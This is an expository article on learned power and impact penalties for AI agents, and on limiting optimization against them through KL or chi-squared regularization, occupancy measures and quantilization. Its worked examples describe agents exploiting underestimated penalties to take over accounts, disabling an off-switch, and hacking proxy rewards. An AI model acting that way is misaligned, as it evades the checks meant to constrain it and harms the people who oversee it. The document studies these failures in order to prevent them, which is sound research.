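# Limiting how hard an AI agent optimizes against learned estimates of its power and impact

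## Learned power penalties and how strong search finds their errors

An AI agent carrying out a task can gain more control over its surroundings than the task needs, or change them in ways nobody asked for. One proposed safeguard is an impact penalty, a number subtracted from the agent's reward that grows with the power a plan brings or the disturbance it causes. Designers can seldom compute that number exactly, so they train a system to estimate it. Because the estimates contain errors, an agent that searches hard for plans with a high reward and a low estimated penalty tends to choose plans whose penalty is greatly underestimated. A designer can improve the estimate or limit how hard the agent searches against it. Researchers have developed theory and run a fair number of experiments on limiting the search, but most of the experiments concern learned rewards, so applying their results to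 learned power penalties is an inference.

### The penalized objective

Reinforcement learning trains an agent on a numerical reward that it collects as it acts. The agent's policy is its rule for acting: for each state of the environment, it gives an action or a probability for each action. Let R be the task reward that a plan earns and P̂ the penalty estimate, the learned reading of how much power or impact the plan brings. The agent optimizes the estimated score

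S = R − λP̂,

where the penalty coefficient λ sets the price of one unit of estimated penalty in units of reward. The designer cares about the true value V = R − P, in which P is the true penalty, the power or impact that the plan really brings. The difference P − P̂ is the underestimate. At λ = 1 the task reward cancels and S − V equals the underestimate exactly, so whatever the score promises beyond the true value is error in the penalty. An agent exploits the estimate when it selects a plan that scores well because P̂ is too low. It needs no intention to deceive for that; an ordinary search for the highest S will do.

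Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the main example of such a penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP). They reasoned that a factory robot which breaks an expensive machine has hampered many objectives at once, among them whatever objective its designers would have written down had they thought longer. So AUP gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and charges it for any change in its ability to achieve them. The measure of ability is the Q-value Qᵢ(s, a): the total discounted reward for auxiliary goal i that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and pursued goal i as well as possible afterwards. AUP compares this with the Q-value of a baseline action ∅, usually doing nothing:

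PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals. If the agent does nothing, it can earn 10 on the first and 5 on the second. If it pushes a crate into a corner, it can earn 4 and 8. The penalty is 6 + 3 = 9 and the scale is 15, so their ratio, which serves as P̂, is 0.6. At λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the push lowers the agent's reward by about 0.4. Dividing by the scale keeps the result roughly independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

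Because of the absolute value, AUP penalizes the agent for becoming more able as well as for becoming less able. An agent penalized only for losses could block its own shutdown without penalty, since staying switched on raises its prospects on nearly every goal. Penalizing gains also makes AUP a penalty on power. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proved that under fairly broad conditions most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation and keep options open. He offers AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact but says he has no method that reliably prevents power-seeking.

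Other impact terms also rely on estimates. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds other agents' expected future returns to the agent's reward, weighted by "caring coefficients". The agent uses a probability distribution over value functions, which is itself an estimate.

### How the estimate goes wrong

Each auxiliary Q-value depends on the best possible behaviour for its goal from that point on. Nobody can write down that behaviour except in small environments, so the agent learns to approximate the Q-values from experience. These approximations may be far off for actions that training rarely covered.

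This hardly mattered in the small gridworlds of the 2019 paper. The agent kept a table with one entry for each pair of state and action and explored for 6,000 episodes, and Turner and colleagues proved that the penalty converges to its correct value with unlimited exploration. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life with billions of states, too many for a table. They used a neural network to approximate the optimal Q-function. They trained the network for a million steps, then held it fixed for 3.9 million more while the agent trained against the resulting penalty, so the network could not correct any error the agent learned to exploit.

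The learned penalty was still useful. On the hardest of the four tasks, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent trained without the penalty and caused 39% of its side effects, though on another task it removed only a quarter of them. When the auxiliary goals came from a higher-dimensional encoding of the game screen, they were harder to learn and side effects mostly increased. Turner and colleagues presume that a poorly learned Q-function was the cause. This gives a little direct evidence that a worse penalty estimate protects less, but they did not test whether the agent had found and used particular errors.

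Work on learning from a fixed dataset explains where such errors come from. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, warns that a Q-function may be unreliable on out-of-distribution actions (those unlike the actions in its data). *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the errors accumulate because the usual update computes each Q-value partly from other estimated Q-values, so an error in one action's value also affects the values of actions that lead to it.

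A penalty can be too low even when every Q-value is exact. In one of the 2019 gridworlds, the agent is shut down unless it disables an off-switch within its first two steps. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now has a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, but comparing the act with actual shutdown would give the correct penalty of 250. At the default settings, the version of AUP that relied on the one-step comparison disabled the switch, and more training would not have helped because the error was in the formula. A version that used a model of the environment to look several steps ahead did not disable it.

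### Why selection favours underestimates

Choosing the plan with the best score tends to select one whose penalty is underestimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose an agent compares n plans with the same reward and the same true penalty P, and each estimate P̂ equals P plus an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The plan with the best score is the one with the lowest P̂, and therefore the lowest error. Its expected underestimate is σ times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 0.56σ for two plans, 0.85σ for three, 1.54σ for ten, and, by the approximation in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, about 2.51σ for a hundred. With a true penalty of 10 and σ = 2, the chosen plan's estimated penalty averages about 6.9 when there are ten plans and about 5 when there are a hundred.

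Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for decision analysis, where a firm ranks projects by estimated value and is then disappointed by the one it picks. The general proof needs one line, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Call the plan with the highest score "chosen" and the plan with the highest true value "best". Then

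S(chosen) − V(chosen) ≥ S(chosen) − V(best) ≥ S(best) − V(best).

The first step holds because no plan has a higher true value than the best one, and the second because no plan has a higher score than the chosen one. If the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the first difference averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to be Gaussian or independent.

Good calibration does not remove the effect. Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied policies that analysts fit to historical data and then evaluate with the fitted model. Such evaluations showed gains of around 60% even where the true effect was zero, and accurate models, randomized data and sample splitting did not prevent this, alone or together. Of the 55 papers they collected from *Management Science*, 53 had used the flawed method.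 The policies were not impact penalties, but the mechanism is the same as the one described above.

The effect is smaller when the plans' true values lie far apart, because noise then seldom changes which plan ranks first. For three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ and errors of standard deviation 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85 at Δ = 0, 0.54 at Δ = 1 and 0.21 at Δ = 2. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, which originally gave 0.22 for Δ = 1 and so made disappointment appear to fall much faster as Δ grows. Errors that all plans share do less harm, because a penalty that is too low by the same amount everywhere does not change the ranking. AUP benefits from this to some extent, since an error common to Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, ∅) cancels when AUP subtracts one from the other.

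AUP also violates the assumption of unbiased estimates, though in a fairly reassuring direction. Its penalty uses the absolute change in Q-values, so random errors can only make an action that changes nothing look as if it changed something, and they raise small penalties on average. Errors are more dangerous for actions whose true penalty is large, because they can cancel a real change.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for how much of a high score is true value and how much is error. The paper states it for learned rewards, but it also applies to S and V at λ = 1. If true values and errors are independent and Gaussian, a plan's expected true value exceeds the mean by the plan's lead in score multiplied by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(error)). Suppose there are a hundred plans whose true values and penalty errors both have a standard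 deviation of 2. The best score is about 7.1 above the mean, and half of that lead is true value. If the errors' standard deviation doubles to 4, the best score rises to about 11.2 above the mean, but the true value in that lead falls from about 3.5 to 2.2.

Even so, the Gaussian case is mild. The expected maximum of n draws is at most σ√(2 ln n), or about 5.3σ for a million plans. By the formula of Gao and colleagues, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, so searching harder can make the chosen plan fall further short of its score but doesn't make it worse in expectation. In their experiments, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell. They conclude that the errors broke the formula's assumptions or that something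 else was at work, and they attribute most of the fall to the proxy leaving its training distribution. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers are better will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise reports that true reward commonly rises and then falls as an agent optimizes a proxy for it. The same problem arises for a power penalty when training never covered some kind of plan and P̂ is badly wrong for every plan of that kind. The off-switch error, a penalty of 1 that should be 250, is just as consistent, but it comes from the penalty formula and would remain however much the training covered.

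### A running example

In this example, an agent maintains a company's computer network. Designers have watched its predecessor for years and know roughly how often that system took each kind of action. Such a trusted or familiar distribution of behaviour is called the base policy, written μ. The new agent chooses among five kinds of plan, with λ = 1 and made-up numbers that keep the arithmetic short.

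| Plan | Share under μ | R | P̂ | P | Score S | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine upkeep | 90% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B: thorough overhaul | 9% | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| C: unfamiliar takeover of accounts, useful for the task | 0.1% | 10 | 2 | 50 | 8 | −40 |
| D: unfamiliar takeover of accounts, of little use | 0.1% | 2 | 0 | 50 | 2 | −48 |
| E: open seizure of administrator rights | 0.8% | 9 | 30 | 30 | −21 | −21 |

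The penalty estimate is exact for A, B and E, which together make up 99.8% of the base policy's choices. The penalty works as intended on E, which the agent avoids even though the plan earns a reward of 9. The estimate is 48 too low for C and 50 too low for D, as might happen if the network that produces P̂ had no examples of a takeover by that route in its training data.

The base policy has an average true value of 0.9 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 − 0.001 × 40 − 0.001 × 48 − 0.008 × 21 = 2.894. Its average score is 2.992, so across ordinary behaviour the estimate is too low by about a tenth of a point. If a designer checked P̂ against careful measurements on a hundred plans drawn from μ, there would be an 82% chance that the sample included neither C nor D, and the designer would then conclude that the estimate is perfect.

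An agent that maximizes S always picks C, which has a score of 8 but a true value of −40. With a perfect estimate, it would pick B, which has a true value of 5. Optimization could therefore have improved on the base policy by about 2.1 points, but it instead does about 43 points worse. Plan D has the larger error but does no damage here, because its low reward keeps its score at 2. The harm from an error depends on whether the search selects the plan with that error, which depends on R and λ as well as on the size of the error.

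### Limiting the search instead of mending the estimate

Optimization strength is how far selection for a high estimated score moves an agent's behaviour away from the base policy μ. An agent that just follows μ has an optimization strength of zero. The maximizer in the example optimizes strongly, because it always chooses a plan that μ produces only one time in a thousand.

Most research on unreliable Q-values tries to improve the estimator and does not limit the search. *Reinforcement Learning* describes two standard fixes. One trains several Q-networks and subtracts a penalty where they disagree. The other, conservative Q-learning, adds a term to the training loss that is meant to keep the estimated values of unfamiliar actions low. Both help keep an agent from overestimating its future reward, but they can make a power penalty too small. Suppose an action would raise the agent's attainable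 utility from 10 to 60. A conservative estimate might put the new value at 12, and AUP would then penalize a change of 2 when the real change is 50. A cautious power penalty needs an upper bound on the size of the change, which low Q-values do not provide.

Better estimates are worth having, and Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more data held up better under optimization. But designers have to know roughly where the errors are before they can fix them, and in the running example the usual check would probably miss them. Limiting the search doesn't require locating the errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, points out that a designer who samples actions from a trusted distribution, and knows that high error is rare in it, has a guarantee without knowing the error at any single point. In the example, it would be enough to know that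 grave misreadings occur in at most 0.2% of what μ does, without knowing which plans are misread.

There are four main ways to limit how hard the agent optimizes. Quantilization has the agent sample at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the base policy's behaviour instead of taking the single best plan. KL regularization subtracts from the objective a multiple of the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times likelier the agent's plans are under its own policy than under the base policy. Early stopping ends the optimization while the estimated score is still rising. Capping the penalty coefficient λ keeps differences in a faulty P̂ from outweighing everything else in the score. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists among AUP's limitations that it has no principled way to set λ and no formal guarantees. The AUP experiments chose λ by trying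 a range of values.

The base policy is easy to confuse with the baseline action ∅ in the AUP formula, which is the reference point the penalty uses to measure change. If an agent compares the world with one in which it had never acted, it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. Turner and colleagues therefore make a new comparison at each step between acting and doing nothing. The base policy is used in the search and is a whole distribution over behaviour, such as the record of a human operator or, in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a language model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It is hard to decide which distribution to trust for this purpose. If the baseline action were used as the base policy, the agent would have to stay close to doing nothing and would be useless. If the agent instead measured its impact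 against its usual behaviour, it would incur only a small penalty for seizing administrator rights if it usually seized them.

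## Measuring distance from the base policy and what each measure guarantees

To limit the search, a designer needs to measure how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the base policy μ. Four measures are in common use, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to plans that μ almost never produces. A learned power penalty is most likely to be badly wrong on those plans. Each measure gives a different upper bound on the expected underestimate, the average of P − P̂ over the plans the agent chooses.

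### Four measures of distance

Let π(x) be the probability that the agent chooses plan x, and μ(x) the probability that the base policy does. The density ratio π(x)/μ(x) is how many times more likely the agent is to choose the plan than the base policy is.

- Maximum density ratio: M = max π(x)/μ(x)
- KL divergence: KL = Σ π(x) ln[π(x)/μ(x)]
- Chi-squared divergence: χ² = Σ [π(x) − μ(x)]²/μ(x), which equals the agent's average density ratio minus 1
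- Total variation: TV = ½ Σ |π(x) − μ(x)|, the amount of probability the agent has shifted from some plans to others

Suppose μ chooses ordinary work 99% of the time and a takeover 1% of the time, and an agent raises the probability of a takeover to 10%. The agent's largest density ratio is 0.1/0.01 = 10. The KL divergence is 0.1 ln 10 + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) = 0.144 nats, the chi-squared divergence is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.909 − 1 = 0.818, and the total variation is 0.09. The table also includes an agent that always takes over, and one that takes over 1% of the time when μ would do so one time in a billion.

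| Takeover under μ | Takeover under π | M | KL (nats) | χ² | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 0.144 | 0.818 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 100% | 100 | 4.61 | 99 | 0.99 |
| one in a billion | 1% | 10 million | 0.151 | 100,000 | 0.01 |

The agents in the top and bottom rows are about equally far from μ in KL divergence, but their chi-squared divergences differ by a factor of more than 100,000. KL depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, so making a plan a million times rarer under μ adds only 14 nats times the probability that the agent chooses it, while chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself. A cap on the largest ratio, M, also limits χ² to at most M − 1 and KL to at most ln M, because an average ratio cannot exceed the largest one. Capping the other measures does not cap M, as the bottom row shows.

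### From distance to a bound on the underestimate

U is the underestimate P − P̂, and m is its average under μ. The agent's expected underestimate is Σ π(x)U(x), which equals Σ μ(x) · [π(x)/μ(x)] · U(x).

If U is never negative, replacing every ratio in that sum by the largest one can only increase it, so the agent's expected underestimate is at most M · m. Quantilization to the best-scoring fraction q makes no plan more than 1/q times likelier, so it multiplies m by at most 1/q. This bound holds however heavy the tail of the error is, as long as the average is finite, but the designer must count overestimates as zero. Suppose instead that overestimates count as negative, and that P̂ is 50 too low for the takeover and about 0.505 too high for ordinary work. The errors then average zero under μ, so the bound would also be zero, but the agent that takes over 10% of the time has an average underestimate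 of about 4.5.

For chi-squared divergence, subtract the base policy's average from the agent's:

E_π[U] − m = Σ μ(x) · [π(x)/μ(x) − 1] · [U(x) − m].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Here those sums are χ² and the variance s² of U under μ, so the expected underestimate is at most m + s√χ² if the variance is finite. With U equal to 50 for the takeover and 0 for ordinary work, m is 0.5 and s is 4.97, so the bound for the 10% agent is 0.5 + 4.97 × 0.905 = 5. This is the agent's exact expected underestimate, because the inequality always holds with equality when there are only two plans.

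The bound for KL divergence comes from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any function f of the plan:

E_π[f] ≤ KL + ln E_μ[exp f].

To prove it, rewrite the last term as the logarithm of an average under π, ln E_π[exp(f) · μ/π]. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, which here is E_π[f] − KL. Now set f = t(U − m) for some positive t. If U is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, meaning that ln E_μ[exp(t(U − m))] is at most t²σ²/2 for every t, then dividing by t gives

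E_π[U] − m ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL). The scale σ can be much larger than the standard deviation when errors are rare and large. In the two-plan case, using the standard deviation of 4.97 as σ would give a "bound" of 3.2, below the true value of 5. Half the range of the errors is always a valid σ, and here it is 25, which gives a bound of 13.9. No finite σ exists for heavy-tailed error, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the expected error can then be arbitrarily large even when the KL divergence is arbitrarily small.

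Total variation gives the simplest bound. A policy at total variation distance TV from the base policy shifts a probability of TV from one set of plans to another, which raises the average of U by at most TV times the range of U. Using this bound therefore requires known limits on the errors.

In the running example, the underestimates for plans C and D, the larger of which is 50, give m = 0.098 and s = 2.19. Suppose the designer wants to guarantee that the agent's expected underestimate is at most 1. The table shows the cap each measure would need and the maximum percentage of the time the agent could then choose plan B, the thorough overhaul, which μ chooses 9% of the time.

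| Measure | Bound on expected underestimate | What the error must satisfy | Cap needed | Largest share for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio | M · m | Finite average, overestimates counted as zero | 10.2 | 92% |
| Chi-squared | m + s√χ² | Finite variance | 0.17 | 21% |
| KL | m + σ√(2·KL) | Sub-Gaussian tail (σ = 25) | 0.00065 nats | 10% |
| Total variation | m + 50 · TV | Known range | 0.018 | 11% |

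The ratio cap gives a good bound here because the errors are rare and large, so their average is small relative to their spread. The bound would be poor if every plan had an underestimate between 0.9 and 1.1. A ratio cap of 10 would then guarantee only that the expected underestimate is at most about 10, although no policy could exceed 1.1. The caps are also more useful for proving bounds than for predicting what an agent will do. For example, an agent that always chose B would be 2.4 nats from μ but would not exploit any errors.

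### Distance in actions and distance in states

So far each plan has been a single choice. An agent that acts over many steps gives a probability to every action in every state, and a designer can compare it with the base policy in two ways. An action distance compares the two policies' action probabilities in the states the agent visits, and averages over those states. An occupancy distance compares their occupancy measures. With γ as the discount factor, the occupancy measure of a policy is

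d(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}],

the discounted share of its time that the policy spends in state s taking action a.

Suppose that at the start of a 1,000-step run the agent can take control of the company's backup servers, and that the base policy μ does so with probability 0.01. If the agent always takes this action and then copies μ in every later state, its action distance from μ is ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats at the first step and zero afterwards, an average of 0.0046 nats per step. But it holds the servers for the whole run, which happens in only one run in a hundred under μ. The KL divergence between the occupancy measures is about 4.6 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is about 99. Taking control of a resource is often a single action that changes every later state.

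Adding up the action distances over the run, instead of averaging them, partly fixes this. The sum of the KL divergences equals the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole runs, because the environment's probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel. The sum therefore also limits how much the policies can differ in the states they visit. However, a limit on the sum has to allow for ordinary improvements at every step. Allowing 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over a run of 1,000 steps, which is enough for the agent to take two actions with certainty that the base policy would each take with probability 0.01.

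### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to the base policy. A proxy reward is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition excludes proxies that lack a positive correlation with the true reward under the base policy, and it makes the base policy's true reward the threshold for failure.

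The estimated score S in the running example fits the definition, because its correlation with the true value V under μ is 0.70 and the policy that maximizes S does far worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation r with the true reward under that policy is at least 1 − ε. At λ = 1 this result applies directly to a learned penalty, since S and V then differ only by the underestimate.

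Their main theorem concerns any policy π that does nothing the base policy never does. Write S(π) and V(π) for averages under π, and σ_S and σ_V for standard deviations under μ. Then

[V(π) − V(μ)]/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · {[S(π) − S(μ)]/σ_S − √((1 − r²) · χ²)},

where χ² is the divergence between the occupancy measures. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz step from above to the standardized proxy minus r times the standardized true reward, a difference whose variance under μ is 1 − r². To maximize the right-hand side, the agent optimizes its score minus σ_S√(1 − r²) times the square root of χ². The weaker the correlation, the heavier the penalty on distance.

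In the running example, the weight is 1.6. If the agent stops choosing plan E, the open seizure of administrator rights, and otherwise follows μ, the theorem guarantees that true value rises by at least 0.10. The actual gain is 0.19. If the agent always chooses B, the theorem guarantees only that true value falls by no more than 6.0. It actually rises by 2.1. Worst-case bounds are typically this loose. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every r between 0 and 1, there are environments where a better policy exists but no policy can raise the bound above zero.

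A designer also has to know r. If a check on plans drawn from μ missed both C and D, as it probably would, the measured correlation would be 1 and the formula would give distance a weight of zero. So the designer still needs a reliable estimate of the total error.

They also prove that penalizing action distance does not guarantee an improvement in true reward. For every f-divergence, a family that includes KL, chi-squared and total variation, and every increasing function of it used as a penalty, there is an environment in which some policy improves the regularized score but earns less true reward than the base policy μ. In their construction, the base policy leaves a good state for a permanently bad one with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the harmful policy does so with probability 2(1 − γ). At γ = 0.999, the chance of leaving rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, a KL divergence of about 0.0004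 nats per step in the good state, while the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from a half to two-thirds. They choose the environment after fixing the penalty, so a larger coefficient might still work in any given environment.

### The experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the distances in five environments. None of them has a power penalty, and only the language-model environment has a learned proxy. The others use hand-written proxies that leave something out:

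- In the traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars earn reward for average speed when the goal is short commutes. Without a limit, a car stops for good on the on-ramp so that highway traffic can flow.
- In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns.
- In the glucose simulation, an insulin controller for diabetic patients has a proxy that gives priority to the cost of insulin over the patient's health.
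- In the tomato gridworld, a robot can stand in a sprinkler from which every plant looks watered.
- In the language-model environment, a reward model with 70 million parameters stands in for one with 8 billion.

The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best coefficient. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Environment | Base policy | No limit | KL, actions | χ², actions | χ², occupancy | Trained on true reward |
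|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | not run |

Every limit prevented the collapse that came with unlimited optimization. The choice between limiting actions and limiting occupancy mattered most for glucose, where giving slightly less insulin at each step adds up to dangerous blood sugar. Limits on actions left the patient no better off than the base policy did, while the occupancy limit captured about 86% of the gain available from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the occupancy limit captured only about 11%. The advantage of chi-squared over KL is less consistent. When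 Laidlaw and colleagues compared states alone in the pandemic simulation, KL did slightly better, scoring −10.24 against −10.68 for chi-squared.

The results depended heavily on the coefficient. In the traffic simulation, using a quarter of the best coefficient for the occupancy limit lowered the median true reward from −1.15 to −54.35, nearly as bad as with no limit. For the language model, chi-squared regularization beat the base policy at five coefficients spanning a factor of a hundred, while KL regularization beat it at two.

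For a language model that gives one response to one prompt, action and occupancy distances are the same. The two KL distances are also the same when each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy distances to differ once developers optimize models over several turns or with tools. An agent with enough access to need a power penalty would usually be optimized in one of these ways.

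### Estimating the distance

Occupancy measures can't be computed exactly in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. When fully trained, the discriminator outputs the logarithm of the density ratio. Their algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), subtracts a penalty based on this output from the agent's reward. For stability, they clip the penalty, and when estimating χ² divergence they discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end. Both steps weaken the response to very rare states, where χ² divergence has its advantage.

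This adds a second learned estimate to the one that the limit was supposed to protect. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that ORPO policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never did. They attribute this to the discriminator receiving too few updates in each round, which led it to underestimate the ratio. Training it for longer greatly reduced these visits. They detected none in the pandemic and glucose environments, but caution that the discriminator may have been unable to detect rare events.

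Liu and colleagues also replace the single proxy with the worst reward that has correlation r with it, and solve for that reward exactly. In units of σ_V, the guaranteed improvement becomes

r·z − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − z²),

where z is the agent's gain in score divided by σ_S. In the running example this raises the guarantee for dropping plan E from 0.10 to 0.13. Always choosing B still has a guarantee below zero, at −4.7. Across their environments the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO and stayed competitive on the actual true reward. They report no principled way to choose r, and point out that Laidlaw and colleagues tuned ORPO by its true reward, which a designer would not have during training.

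*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures distance in the compressed internal representation that a reward model computes from each response. The aim is to leave the policy more freedom than a token-by-token KL penalty does. Applying this idea to a power penalty is risky because, if the network behind P̂ represents an unfamiliar takeover much as it represents routine upkeep, a distance computed from that representation may also be small.

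### Trust regions

Many training algorithms limit how far a policy moves, but they measure from the policy before the latest update rather than from the base policy. *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main versions. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits the KL divergence of each update, and the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO) approximates this with a simpler objective. The paper's own method keeps each action's density ratio to the previous policy between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Such limits keep training stable, because the data that guide an update come from the previous policy.

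Limits on each update do not limit the total distance from μ. With ε = 0.2, an action can become 1.2 times as likely at each update, so its probability can rise from 1% to 55% in 22 updates. KL limits also compound. If a Gaussian policy with fixed variance shifts its mean by the same amount in the same direction at every update, its KL divergence from the starting point grows with the square of the number of updates. After 500 updates of 0.001 nats each, the divergence would be 250 nats.

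The experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues support this, although they were not designed to test it. They trained the non-language agents with PPO and a KL target of between 0.001 and 0.02 nats per update, and in three of the four environments they started training from the base policy. Without a penalty on distance from the base policy, the agents hacked the proxy in all four environments. Ao and colleagues prove that their ideal update never lowers the expected value of the reward that the agent optimizes. For an agent with a faulty power penalty, that reward is S, so V may still fall at every step.

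A penalty on distance from the base policy can become something like a trust region if the designer repeatedly resets the reference policy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that resetting the reference model of a KL penalty during training led to flatter regions of the objective, where the reward model was more accurate. That may be a good reason to reset, but after each reset the penalty measures distance from a policy that has already been optimized against the learned reward.

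*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses no reference policy. Before learning from a new experience, the agent forecasts its policy with and without that experience, scores both policies with its current value estimates, and rejects the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four gridworlds and three robot-control tasks, this performed about as well as training on the true reward. If the value estimates are accurate to within ε, each accepted experience lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. This guarantee applies to one update at a time, so small losses could add up over a long run. It also requires the estimates to be accurate for both forecast policies, and that assumption fails when an agent finds a kind of takeover its penalty network has never seen.

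## Quantilization: sampling from the best fraction of ordinary behaviour

A cap on the maximum density ratio limits the expected underestimate even when the errors are heavy-tailed. A quantilizer is the agent that earns the highest expected score under such a cap. Jessica Taylor introduced it in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety theory.

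A quantilizer needs a base policy μ, a way of scoring plans, and a fraction q. It chooses as follows:

1. Score every plan that μ could produce.
2. Rank the plans from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Go down the ranking, adding up the probabilities that μ gives to the plans, and stop when the total reaches q. If a plan would take the total past q, keep only the part of its probability that fits.
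4. Pick one of the kept plans at random, giving each a probability equal to its kept probability divided by q.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore picks at random from the top 10% of what μ does. The agent copies μ when q = 1, and its choice approaches the highest-scoring plan that μ ever produces as q approaches zero. It only chooses plans that μ could also choose, whatever the value of q.

### Taylor's guarantee

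The bound that a capped density ratio places on the underestimate holds for any cost c(x) that is never negative. If Q(x) is the probability that the quantilizer picks plan x, step 4 makes Q(x) at most μ(x)/q, so

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ [μ(x)/q] · c(x) = E_μ[c]/q.

MIRI's announcement of Taylor's results, *New paper*, explains that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

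The proof does not depend on how the agent scores plans, so the bound covers costs that the designer never thought of. The cost can be the true penalty P itself, or it can be 1 for a takeover and 0 for everything else, in which case the bound limits the probability of a takeover. The bound also applies to delegation, where an agent that only has to find a good enough plan might build a maximizer to do the work. If μ builds a maximizer one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most one time in 100,000.

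Taylor also proved that, with a suitable q, no policy guarantees a higher true value than the quantilizer. Suppose a designer knows only that underestimates are never negative and that their average under μ is m. Any policy π with a maximum density ratio of M reaches that ratio on some plan x. If all the error is in that plan, the underestimate there is m/μ(x), and the agent's expected underestimate is π(x) · m/μ(x) = M · m. At λ = 1, the policy can therefore guarantee a true value of at most its expected score minus M · m. Among policies with a ratio of at most M, the quantilizer with q = 1/M has the highest expected score, because it gives the best plan as much probability as the cap allows before moving to the next.

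Some agents with a similar aim have no guarantee. In the forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey considers agents that maximize a weighted sum of the score and a reward for imitating the base policy. Such an agent tends to settle on one action. If actions vary continuously, as a robot's movements do, any single action has probability zero under μ, so the density ratio and the possible loss are both unbounded.

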